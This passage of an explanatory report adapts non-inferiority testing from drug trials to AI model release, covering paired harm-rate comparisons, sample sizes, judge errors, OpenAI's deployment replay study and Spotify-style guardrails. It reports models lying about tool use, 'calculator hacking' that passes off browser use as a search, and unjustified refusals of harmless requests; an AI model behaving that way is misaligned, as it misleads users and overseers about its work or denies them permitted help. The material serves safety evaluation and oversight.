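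Both models then answer under the same settings, including the system prompt, tools and length limits, and if possible on the same servers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changed the behaviour of two small open models. Scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. The settings should also match those users will get. One of Kaplan's models, trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, scored about the same as a version trained on correct advice when it reasoned before answering, but 30 points worse with reasoning switched off.

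The developer also needs a rule for prompts a model fails to answer. When a reply ran out of space, Kaplan discarded it and asked again, but later found signs that this had hidden part of the change.

Graders label the responses without knowing which model wrote them, because a grader who hopes the new model will ship may otherwise judge it more leniently. The developer then subtracts the reference model's harm rate from the new model's. The new model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for this difference is below the margin.

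### Why pairing helps

Suppose the two models answer 8,400 prompts, with these results:

| | Reference harmless | Reference harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate harmless** | 8,148 | 76 |
| **Candidate harmful** | 92 | 84 |

Both models gave harmful responses on 84 prompts, and neither did on 8,148. These prompts add the same amount to each model's harm rate, so they cancel out of the difference. The whole difference comes from the other 168 prompts, called discordant, on which exactly one model gave a harmful response.

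Write $b$ for the number of prompts on which only the candidate's response was harmful, $c$ for the number on which only the reference model's was, and $n$ for the total. The estimated difference and its standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Here $\hat d$ is 16/8,400, or 0.19 percentage points, and the standard error is 0.154 points. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.49 points, just below the non-inferiority margin of 0.5 points, so the candidate passes. If there had been one more prompt on which only the candidate's response was harmful, the upper end would have been 0.51 points and the candidate would have failed.

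If each model had answered its own set of 8,400 prompts and produced the same two harm rates, the standard error would have been 0.216 points. The upper end of the interval would have been 0.61, and the candidate would have failed. Pairing narrows the interval because some prompts are likely to elicit a harmful response from either model.

The statistician McNemar showed in 1947 that only discordant cases, here the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, count in a comparison of this kind. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applied his test to models compressed to run on less computing power. One change to Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, lowered its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points on about 25,000 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the decline was clearly real. Treating the two sets of answers as independent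 would have more than doubled the standard error.

Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect damage, so releasing every candidate that their test did not flag would mean applying the "no detected harm" rule again. For a release decision, a company should use the same paired data but compare the interval with a non-inferiority margin.

They also recommend dropping questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ. They ran the original model ten times on a large benchmark and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% of the questions on which a heavily compressed version gave a different result. That works for compressed models, which are near copies of the original. It would be risky for a new model, which may have a new weakness on prompts that the reference always handled well. Dropping prompts also changes the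 margin, because removing half of them, all concordant, doubles the measured difference.

### How many prompts the test needs

For two models that are truly equal, the approximate number of prompts is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\psi}{M^2}$$

where $\psi$ is the discordant share (the proportion of prompts that are discordant) and $M$ is the margin. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The value of $z_\beta$ is 1.28 for 90% power, meaning that a candidate as safe as the reference has a 90% chance of passing.

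Suppose both models have a harm rate of 2%, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, and 2% of the prompts are discordant. The formula gives $10.5 \times 0.02 / 0.005^2$, or about 8,400 prompts. For separate prompt sets, $\psi$ is replaced by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the harm rate. This equals 0.0392, so each model needs about 16,500 prompts of its own. Graders would therefore have to label about 33,000 responses in the separate design, compared with 16,800 in the paired one.

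The saving depends on how often the two models fail on the same prompts:

| Discordant share (both harm rates 2%) | Prompts for a 0.5-point margin | Prompts for a 0.25-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,200 | 16,800 |
| 2% | 8,400 | 33,600 |
| 3% | 12,600 | 50,400 |
| 3.92% | 16,500 | 65,900 |

In the last row, a harmful response from one model does not make a harmful response from the other more likely, so the only benefit of pairing is not having to collect a second set of prompts.

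A developer can estimate the discordant share in advance by running two earlier models on some of the prompts. The share may be very small if the models are nearly identical. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examines a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. In its strict form, the technique should leave the larger model's output unchanged. Only 10 of 2,859 paired responses (0.35%) changed between safe and unsafe. At that share, about 1,500 prompts would be enough for a half-point margin. The paper's 3-point margin is much wider than such data require.

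The formula also assumes that the candidate is exactly as safe as the reference. If the candidate is actually 0.1 points worse, the test needs about 13,100 prompts to give it the same chance of passing, and if it is 0.25 points worse, about 33,600. A developer who expects a small loss of safety should plan for a much larger test.

Existing safety test sets can be far too small for this. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 538 Chinese prompts about harmful topics and found unsafe-response rates of 0.93% to 3.35%. With 538 prompts and a discordant share of 2%, the upper end of the interval would be 1.2 percentage points even if the two models had the same observed rate.

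*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, computes how many test items a developer needs to detect a given gap. The developer needs roughly the same number to exclude a gap of that size when the models are equal.

### The cost of rare harms

For rare harms, the number of harmful events matters more than the number of prompts. If the two models have equal exposure (the same number of interactions each) and a ratio margin of $R$, the total number of events needed is about

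$$D = \frac{4\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

With 90% power, this formula gives 122 events for the FDA's diabetes limit of 1.8 and 611 for the limit of 1.3. If each model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 interactions, collecting 611 events would take about 6 million interactions, or 3 million per model. Collecting 122 events would take about 1.2 million interactions in total.

These figures assume that the two models' failures are unrelated. If half of each model's failures came on prompts where the other also failed, about half as many events would be enough. But if almost every prompt has a small chance of causing a failure, the two models will rarely fail on the same one, and pairing will help little.

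Harder prompts produce harmful events faster. When Yang and colleagues disguised their prompts with tricks such as hidden messages and altered characters, unsafe-response rates rose to between 11.68% and 30.05%. If harder prompts raised a rate of one in 10,000 to one in 100, collecting the 611 events would take about 61,000 responses. The developer would again have to assume that the ratio between the models is the same in ordinary use as on the harder prompts.

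### Related prompts and random responses

The sample size formula treats every prompt as independent. But testers often write one question and produce several paraphrases of it, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the correlation between them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, the test that needed 8,400 independent prompts would need about 25,000.

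To allow for this, analysts can repeatedly draw random samples of whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, and measure how much the difference between the models varies. The number of separate questions then limits the precision. Kaplan points out that a well-known test of misaligned behaviour has only eight questions, so thousands of replies still provide only eight independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points.

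*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) adapts the non-inferiority test to the related data produced by testing two models on the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the correction for related data to more than two models, which a company would need to rank several candidates.

A model's answers to the same prompt can also vary between runs. Kübler and colleagues turned off random sampling and ran the same model on the same questions again, or on different hardware or software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still switched between right and wrong because of tiny rounding differences in the calculations. Most chat products sample their responses at random, which adds more variation.

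In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separated the variation between responses to the same question from the variation between questions. In paired comparisons, the variation between responses was usually larger, so averaging several responses to each question can make a test much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing, about 8 points if it uses pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages responses.

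Averaging takes more computation. Suppose the variance between responses is four times the variance between prompts, which is roughly what Wang found on a set of maths problems. Taking four responses per prompt would cut the 8,400 prompts in the earlier example to about 3,400, but each model would have to write about 13,400 responses instead of 8,400. This makes sense if good prompts are scarce, but otherwise it is better to use new ones. Repeating the test on the same prompts also can't show whether the result would hold on different prompts, however consistent the repeats are.

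### Errors by automated judges

An automated judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Write $s$ for the share of harmful responses that it catches, $f$ for the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, and $p$ for the true harm rate. The measured harm rate is then

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

When few responses are harmful, most of those a judge flags can be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge whose two error rates are 10% and 30%. If such a judge missed 10% of harmful responses and flagged 30% of harmless ones, a model with a true harm rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 31%.

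If a judge has the same error rates for both models, two equally safe models will still look equally safe. Kaplan's argument that such errors cancel in a comparison holds only in this case. If the models differ, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$, where $s$ is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. If $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 1%, a true increase of 0.63 percentage points in the rate of harmful responses looks like 0.5. This makes the test more lenient, and the developer would have to lower the margin on the measured scale from 0.5 points to about 0.4 to compensate.

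Random false alarms also create discordant prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses at random, the discordant share in the earlier example would rise from 2% to nearly 4%, and the test would need almost twice as many prompts. Kaplan found that the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, and concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge. But few of Kaplan's scores were as close to 0% or 100% as a 2% harm rate, so this conclusion may not hold for rare harms.

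The judge's errors distort the comparison more when their rates differ between the models. Suppose the true harm rates are 2.0% for the reference and 2.5% for the candidate, and the judge catches 90% of the reference's harmful responses but only 70% of the candidate's, perhaps because the candidate writes more politely. With no false alarms, the measured rates are 1.80% and 1.75%, so the more dangerous model looks slightly safer. Hiding the models' names from the judge would not prevent this, because the judge still sees how each one writes.

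Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. The judge was much worse overall at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. More questions would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The same arithmetic applies to harm labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that with a badly biased judge, uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

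Analysts can use a sample of human-labeled responses to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Fiedler warns against measuring those errors on one model and applying the correction to both. In the biology example, doing so made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model's score with labels for its own responses put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's accuracy on each model separately, and making weaker claims if the figures are low or clearly different.

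This is harder at low harm rates, because a random sample of 500 responses would contain only about ten harmful ones. Reviewers could instead read the responses to all 168 discordant prompts in the earlier example. They would also have to look for harmful responses that the judge missed among the 8,148 prompts where it found no harm. A second judge that flags anything doubtful could help them choose which of those to read.

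### Replaying past conversations

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to predict how a new model will behave in ordinary use by replaying real conversations with it before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled user messages from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had the new model write the next response. An automated audit searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted 20 known kinds, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way to check their predictions.

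The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and left out business customers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that provoked bad responses in the past, covered nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For those nine, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing tests in 7. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the gap was smaller, with replay correct in 20 and the existing tests in 16. Replay also predicted some rates accurately. Lying about tools rose from 65 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 207 in GPT-5.4, where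 replay had predicted 198.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

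For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. The researchers registered a first set of predictions on 6 March 2026, then improved the method and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, although both corrections made replay look worse.

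A method that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 cannot show that a new model's real harm rate is within 1.3 times the old one's. A developer could get a fairer comparison by replaying the same conversations with both models, since flaws in the replay system that affect both equally would largely cancel. The comparison would still need enough harmful events. For a harm that occurs 25 times in 100,000 responses, 200,000 conversations would produce about 50 events per model, or 100 in total, fewer than the 122 needed for a margin of 1.8.

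Replay also can't find very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses deliberately provocative tests for rarer harms. The method covers only one response at a time, and past conversations may not resemble what people will ask a more capable model to do. Conversations that involve tools are especially hard to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a model trying to tell its imitations from real sessions did little better than chance.

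Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. About 64% of the time, the method still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

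## Requiring equal safety before gains count

A company that replaces a chatbot has several harm rates to check, and it also wants to know whether the new model is any better. It needs a rule that turns all of these results into one decision. A strict version has two conditions:

1. The candidate is non-inferior to the reference model on every safety measure.
2. The candidate is superior to the reference model on at least one measure of usefulness.

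If the candidate fails the first condition, the company keeps the reference model, however large the gains.

### Origins in drug trials

Statisticians developed this kind of rule for trials that measure several outcomes, or endpoints. Perlman and Wu (2004) explain in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints* that researchers often prefer a treatment that is superior on at least one endpoint and not meaningfully worse on the others. Bloch and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2001 and in 2007 published a version that makes fewer assumptions about the data's distribution.

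In the version for drugs, any endpoint can supply the gain, including a safety endpoint. For example, *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care* (Todd, Euden and colleagues, 2026) reports PRONTO, a trial in emergency departments in England and Wales. The patients had suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For half of them, doctors could use a rapid blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection. The researchers would judge the test an improvement if fewer patients started intravenous antibiotics within three hours and deaths within 28 days were non-inferior, with a margin of 2.5 percentage points. They would also judge it an improvement if it reduced deaths.

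Among the 5,453 patients in the main analysis, 48.4% of the blood test group started antibiotics within the time limit, compared with 48.2% of the others, so the intended benefit did not appear. But 13.6% of the blood test group died, compared with 16.6% of the others, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The blood test therefore qualified by the second route, although Todd and colleagues could not explain the fall in deaths.

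Under the strict rule it would have failed because it showed no gain in usefulness. A company that applied the same rule to models would reject one that was clearly safer and just as useful, which makes little sense. The company can avoid this by counting lower harm rates as gains, as long as it decides to do so before the test and adjusts for the extra chance of passing that this creates.

### Why only the gains need a correction

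If a drug company can claim success on any one of several endpoints, each endpoint gives a useless drug another chance to succeed by luck. With ten independent endpoints and a 2.5% error rate for each, a useless drug succeeds about 22% of the time, according to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of endpoints, so a company with two measures of usefulness would test each at 1.25%.

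The safety tests need no such correction, because the candidate has to pass all of them. Suppose a candidate is acceptable in seven harm categories but exceeds the margin in the eighth. The company will release it by mistake only if it passes the test for the eighth category, and the probability of that is at most 2.5%. The other seven tests can stop the candidate but can't help it. If $j$ is a category in which the candidate exceeds the margin, then

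$$P(\text{passes every safety test}) \;\le\; P(\text{passes test } j) \;\le\; 0.025$$

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children hospitalised*, the analysis plan for the BATCH trial, gives the same reason for leaving out a correction. The trial would count as a success only if a safety outcome was non-inferior and children also spent less time on intravenous antibiotics.

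The true error rate is often far below 2.5%. A candidate exactly at the margin in two independent categories passes both tests only about 0.06% of the time. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations from 2008 in which most tests of the combined rule were very conservative. A conservative test passes fewer bad candidates but also fails more good ones.

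### The price in power

A candidate that is exactly as safe as the reference can still fail any one test by chance. If each of eight independent tests has 90% power, the candidate passes all eight with probability $0.9^8$, or about 43%. For a 90% chance of passing all eight, each test needs about 98.7% power.

The next table shows how demanding this is when both models have a harm rate of 2% in every category, 2% of prompts are discordant and the margin is half a percentage point.

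| Harm categories | Chance of passing all, at 90% power each | Power each test needs for a 90% joint chance | Prompts per category | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% | 11,400 | 34,200 |
| 8 | 43% | 98.7% | 14,000 | 112,000 |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 16,300 | 326,000 |

Going from one category to eight raises the number of prompts needed in each by only two-thirds, even with the extra power. Most of the growth in the total comes from having more categories. A company that also applied the Bonferroni correction to the safety tests, out of habit, would need about 19,700 prompts in each of the eight categories instead of 14,000, even though it already had the protection that the correction provides.

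These figures assume that chance errors are independent across categories, which is reasonable if each category has its own prompts. If graders check the same responses for several kinds of harm, the errors will partly coincide and the chance of passing every category will be higher.

Drug trials lose power in the same way when they must succeed on several endpoints. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen et al., 2007), a report by a drug industry expert team, notes that regulators require this for quite a few disorders. For rare diseases, a large enough trial may be impossible, as *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out. Some have suggested raising the allowed error rate for each endpoint from 5% to 6% or 7% to recover power. The FDA rejects this because it requires success on every endpoint only when each one is critical, and a looser test would weaken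 the evidence on all of them. It advises companies to think carefully before requiring success on more than two endpoints.

An AI developer with dozens of harm categories can't follow that advice literally, but it has both a statistical and a practical reason to keep formal margins for the most serious harms.

### Spotify's rule for product changes

Technology companies use a similar rule for A/B tests, in which some users get a new version of a product and others keep the old one. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, the music streaming company. It sorts measurements into four kinds:

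- **Success metrics** are those the change should improve. Spotify runs a superiority test on each.
- **Guardrail metrics** must not get worse by more than a margin. Spotify runs a non-inferiority test on each.
- **Deterioration metrics** have no margin. Spotify only checks whether they have become significantly worse.
- **Quality metrics** show whether the experiment itself worked, for example whether the two groups have the planned sizes.

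For a change meant to increase music listening, minutes of music could be the success metric and minutes of podcasts a guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music. The share of users whose app crashes could be a deterioration metric.

Spotify recommends releasing a change if at least one success metric is significantly better, every guardrail metric is non-inferior, no metric is significantly worse, and no quality check fails.

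Write $S$ for the number of success metrics, $G$ for the number of guardrails, $\alpha$ for the error rate Spotify will accept for the whole decision, and $\beta$ for the acceptable chance of missing a good change. For the first two conditions, Spotify tests each success metric at $\alpha/S$ and each guardrail at the full $\alpha$, and plans every one of these tests for a power of

$$1-\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

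The extra 1 is for the success metrics, which together count as one requirement. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the decision then has error rates of at most $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however the metrics are correlated. The deterioration and quality checks can only make a false success less likely, but they sometimes block a good change by chance. If their combined false alarm rate is $\alpha_-$, the $\beta$ in the formula becomes $(\beta-\alpha_-)/(1-\alpha_-)$, so each test needs even more power.

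They simulated a rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks, aiming for 80% power. When the change was good and the metrics were independent, the rule approved it 26% of the time without corrections. Correcting the error rates alone raised this to 32%, and Spotify's method raised it to 86%. Without corrections, all five guardrails passed together 33% of the time when they were independent and 77% when they were almost perfectly correlated.

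Spotify's experimenters choose their own margins, so Spotify also tests each guardrail for significant deterioration. This second test detects guardrails that pass the non-inferiority test but are significantly worse. The two tests cannot conflict if the sample is only as large as the margin requires and the deterioration test's false alarm rate is below the planned chance of missing a good change. A conflict therefore suggests that the sample was large enough for a narrower margin.

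AI developers could add the same test to their harm categories. In a very large evaluation, though, it would block a candidate over a loss too small to matter, making the margin irrelevant. A more workable version might require someone outside the training team to approve any candidate that is non-inferior but statistically significantly worse.

Deterioration metrics give weaker protection, since they follow the "no detected harm" rule. Schultzberg and colleagues accept this for some metrics because experimenters then don't have to choose a margin. A developer could make the same compromise for minor harms but not for serious ones. Schultzberg and colleagues also report that experimenters hesitate to make a metric a guardrail if it would need a very large sample. They argue that if the metric still influences the decision informally, leaving it out of the guardrails only means managing the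 risk badly.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company tests for three kinds of harm: dangerous medical advice, hateful content and help with cyberattacks. The reference model has a harm rate of 2% for each, and the margin is half a percentage point. A model can lower its harm rates by refusing more requests, so the company also measures unjustified refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. The margin for these is one percentage point.

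A candidate can show a gain through either a lower rate of unjustified refusals or a higher helpfulness score, which is the share of ordinary tasks the model completes correctly. The company tests each at the 1.25% significance level, which corresponds to a 97.5% confidence interval.

That makes four non-inferiority tests and one hurdle for gains. For a 90% joint chance, Spotify's formula requires 98% power in each, or about 12,900 prompts per harm category. The company uses 13,000, along with 9,000 harmless requests and 3,000 ordinary tasks. Here is how two different candidates would fare, with each interval giving the candidate's rate minus the reference model's in percentage points:

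| Measure | Requirement | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Upper end below 0.5 | −0.32 to 0.17 | −0.27 to 0.21 |
| Hateful content | Upper end below 0.5 | −0.43 to 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.29 |
| Help with cyberattacks | Upper end below 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.52 | −0.15 to 0.34 |
| Unjustified refusals | Upper end below 1.0 | −1.98 to −1.02 | −0.54 to 0.43 |
| Helpfulness (97.5% interval) | Lower end above 0, unless refusals are superior | 4.1 to 7.9 | 0.3 to 4.1 |

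Candidate B passes because it is non-inferior on all four measures that have a margin, and its task completion rate is about 2.2 percentage points higher than the reference model's.

Candidate A completes 6 percentage points more tasks than the reference model and cuts unjustified refusals from 6% to 4.5%, but it fails the non-inferiority test for cyberattacks. On 148 prompts, only A gave a harmful response, and on 112, only the reference model did, so A's rate of harmful responses was 0.28 points higher. A would have passed if three of those 148 responses had been harmless.

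A weighted average would reverse the decision. Suppose the company adds up the changes and counts a point of harm ten times as heavily as a point of helpfulness or refusals. A then scores about 7.3 and B about 1.2. A's score would stay above zero until its harm rate on cyberattacks rose by one percentage point, twice the margin.

Averaging hides the problem even if the company leaves usefulness out of its average. A did slightly better than the reference on medical advice and hateful content, so over all 39,000 harm prompts it gave only two more harmful responses than the reference. In a single test of the pooled harm rate, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.15 points and A would pass easily. The FDA warns of the same problem in trials that combine outcomes such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks into one endpoint, because the combined result can look favourable while the most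 important component gets worse.

### When the rule blocks a large benefit

Candidate A's developers could fairly complain that their users lose a much better model because of a small increase in one kind of harm, measured on prompts that testers may have written to provoke it.

They can't complain that the loss is uncertain, though. With 98% power in each test, the confidence interval for a harm category is slightly less than half a percentage point wide. If its upper end is above 0.5 points, its lower end must be above zero, so any candidate that fails is also significantly worse than the reference. In a smaller test, a good candidate could fail for lack of data, and the solution would be to use more prompts. More prompts could also help A pass. If its true increase is 0.28 points, a new test with about 42,000 fresh cyberattack prompts would give it a 90% chance of passing that category.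 If A passed, the company would know that it was worse than the reference but within the margin.

If an increase of 0.28 points is trivial, the company should have chosen a wider margin. *Re-formulating non-inferiority trials as superiority trials* describes the margin as the loss of efficacy that researchers accept in return for other improvements. If the company sets the margin before the test, nobody can adjust it to suit a particular model. The European Medicines Agency's objection to widening a margin because of a drug's expected advantages still applies, so the company should use the same margin for every ordinary release. Otherwise each team will argue that its own model deserves a wider one.

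This reply works only if the margin is sensible. In ADAPT-Sepsis, another British trial of procalcitonin testing, the margin for deaths within 28 days was 5.4 percentage points, more than twice PRONTO's. According to *A Practical Guide to the Roles of Procalcitonin Measurement*, daily testing shortened antibiotic treatment by an average of 0.88 days. Deaths were 1.57 points higher, with a confidence interval from −2.18 to 5.32. The trial met both conditions, since deaths were non-inferior and antibiotic use fell, but it would have failed with PRONTO's margin. Its data could not exclude five extra deaths per 100 patients, in return for shortening treatment by less than a day.

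Some statisticians would rather not use a margin. *Re-formulating non-inferiority trials as superiority trials* proposes combining efficacy and the other advantages into one outcome and testing that for superiority, since a treatment can be better overall without being better on each part. Researchers would still have to judge how much of one part is worth how much of another when they decide how to combine them. AI models add a further difficulty, because the people who benefit from a more helpful model are mostly its users, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used it. A single score lets the users' gains cancel out the victims' losses, which a separate limit for each harm would prevent.

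Weights are more useful at an earlier stage. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* describes a trial design that Jaki and Hampson published in 2016. Partway through the trial, researchers use a weighted sum to choose the most promising dose, which must then succeed on every endpoint separately. An AI developer could rank its candidates this way on development prompts and send the best one to the full test. It should first drop any that look likely to exceed a margin, or it might choose A over B and have nothing to release.

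A few models might offer benefits so large that exceeding a margin would be worth it, for example by helping researchers find treatments for a deadly disease. The rule has no exception for them. A company could allow exceptions if someone outside the training team decides on each one and the company publishes the interval, the margin and the reason. It should still record that the model failed the safety test.

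## Whether the evaluation could detect a less safe model

A candidate may pass every safety test because it is about as safe as the reference model, or because the tests can't detect a difference in safety between the two. Similar results count in favor of non-inferiority, and many faults in an evaluation make results more similar.

In a superiority trial, these faults make it harder for a company to prove that its drug works. If patients often forget to take the drug, for example, its benefit over a placebo looks smaller. But if patients in a non-inferiority trial forget both the new drug and the old one, the two groups' results move closer together and an inferior drug can pass. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine investigators who botch the randomisation, so that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the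 old one. The groups will then do about equally well however bad the new drug is, and it will probably count as non-inferior. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by misconfiguring the evaluation so that both sets of prompts go to one model.

Random error widens the confidence interval, which makes the candidate more likely to fail. Companies therefore have a strong reason to reduce it, as the FDA points out in its guidance on control groups, but less reason to fix faults that shrink the difference between the models, because those faults make the candidate more likely to pass.

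### Assay sensitivity and the constancy assumption

Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to tell a better treatment from a worse one. A trial that finds a difference demonstrates this ability, but a successful non-inferiority trial usually doesn't. Regulators therefore look at whether similar past trials detected differences and whether the investigators ran the new one well.

Antidepressants have beaten placebos in many trials, but even well-run trials often fail to show a benefit, partly because many patients improve on a placebo. If a new antidepressant matches an old one in a trial without a placebo group, it may be that both drugs worked or that neither did. The European Medicines Agency advises against a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group when assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start.

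AI developers can also check whether differences found in past tests appeared in ordinary use. In OpenAI's replay study, the company's existing tests predicted the right direction for only 7 of 13 large changes in misbehaviour.

Regulators also rely on the constancy assumption, that the comparator works as well now as it did in the trials that established its effect. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took diuretics and often digoxin. Doctors have since added beta blockers and spironolactone to the usual treatment, and the old trials didn't measure how much ACE inhibitors help patients who also take those drugs. If the benefit is now smaller, a margin based on the old trials is too wide.

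A reference model that was safe a year ago may be a poor standard today, even though its weights haven't changed, because people discover new ways to manipulate it and the company may alter its filters or tools. The developer can rerun it and should compare the new score with the original. The FDA treats an unusually high or low cure rate on the established drug as a warning sign. Likewise, if the reference gave harmful responses to 2% of prompts at its release and to 0.5% of the same prompts now, the developer should find out why before trusting the comparison, because the judge may have become more lenient.

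### Patients who do not follow their assigned treatment

In almost every trial, some patients stop their treatment or switch to the other one. Investigators usually still count them in their original group, because moving them would undo the randomisation. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis.

Suppose 10% of each group switches to the other treatment. Each group's result is then 90% the effect of its own treatment and 10% the effect of the other, so the observed difference is only 80% of the true one. More generally, if a share $k$ of each group switches and the new drug is worse by exactly the margin $M$, its chance of passing is about

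$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(-1.96 + 2k\,\frac{M}{SE}\right)$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the difference and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. With no switching, the chance is 2.5%. With 10% switching, it is about 8% in a trial with 80% power and 9.5% in one with 90% power. This agrees with Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, who report that 10% switching can raise the rate of false non-inferiority findings from 2.5% to 8–10%. The simulations in *Statistical considerations in the design and analysis of non-inferiority trials* also produced rates as high as 10%.

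A larger trial increases the false-pass rate, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Doubling the size of the trial with 90% power would raise the rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

Leaving out the patients who switched can introduce a different bias. Mo and colleagues describe a rheumatoid arthritis trial that compared reduced doses with full treatment. In the reduced-dose group, 37% stayed on full treatment because their disease was poorly controlled. In the full-treatment group, 15% had their doses reduced because their disease was mild or they had side effects. Excluding these patients may have left the reduced-dose group with more people with mild disease, who would have done well anyway. The trial found non-inferiority with or without them, but both analyses may have favoured the reduced dose.

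If patients stop taking a new drug and take nothing instead, the drug will usually look worse than it is, so switching doesn't always favor the new treatment.

An AI product can have the same problem if it sends some prompts to another model, for example when its main model is busy. If 10% of each model's prompts reach the other model, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth. It could shrink much more if the system sends the candidate's most dangerous prompts to the reference, because the reference's responses would be counted as the candidate's. Testing with this routing is a fair test of the product if users will get the same routing, but it doesn't test the candidate itself. Developers should record which model wrote each response.

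### How an evaluation can hide a difference

**Easy prompts.** In regions where malaria is common, adults often recover without treatment, so an ineffective drug can seem to work well in adults while often failing in children. Similarly, prompts that every model handles safely can hide a candidate's failures on harder ones. Suppose that on 10,000 difficult prompts the reference gives 200 harmful responses and the candidate gives 300. The candidate's rate is one percentage point higher, so it fails a test with a margin of half a point. If the developer adds 30,000 prompts that both models always handle safely, the rates fall to 0.50% and 0.75%. If 300 prompts drew a harmful response from only one of the two models, the upper end of the confidence interval is now about 0.34 points, and the same candidate passes. With a ratio margin of 1.3, the candidate fails both tests, because its rate is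 1.5 times the reference's in each. A developer who uses a difference margin has to choose it for a particular mix of prompts and keep that mix.

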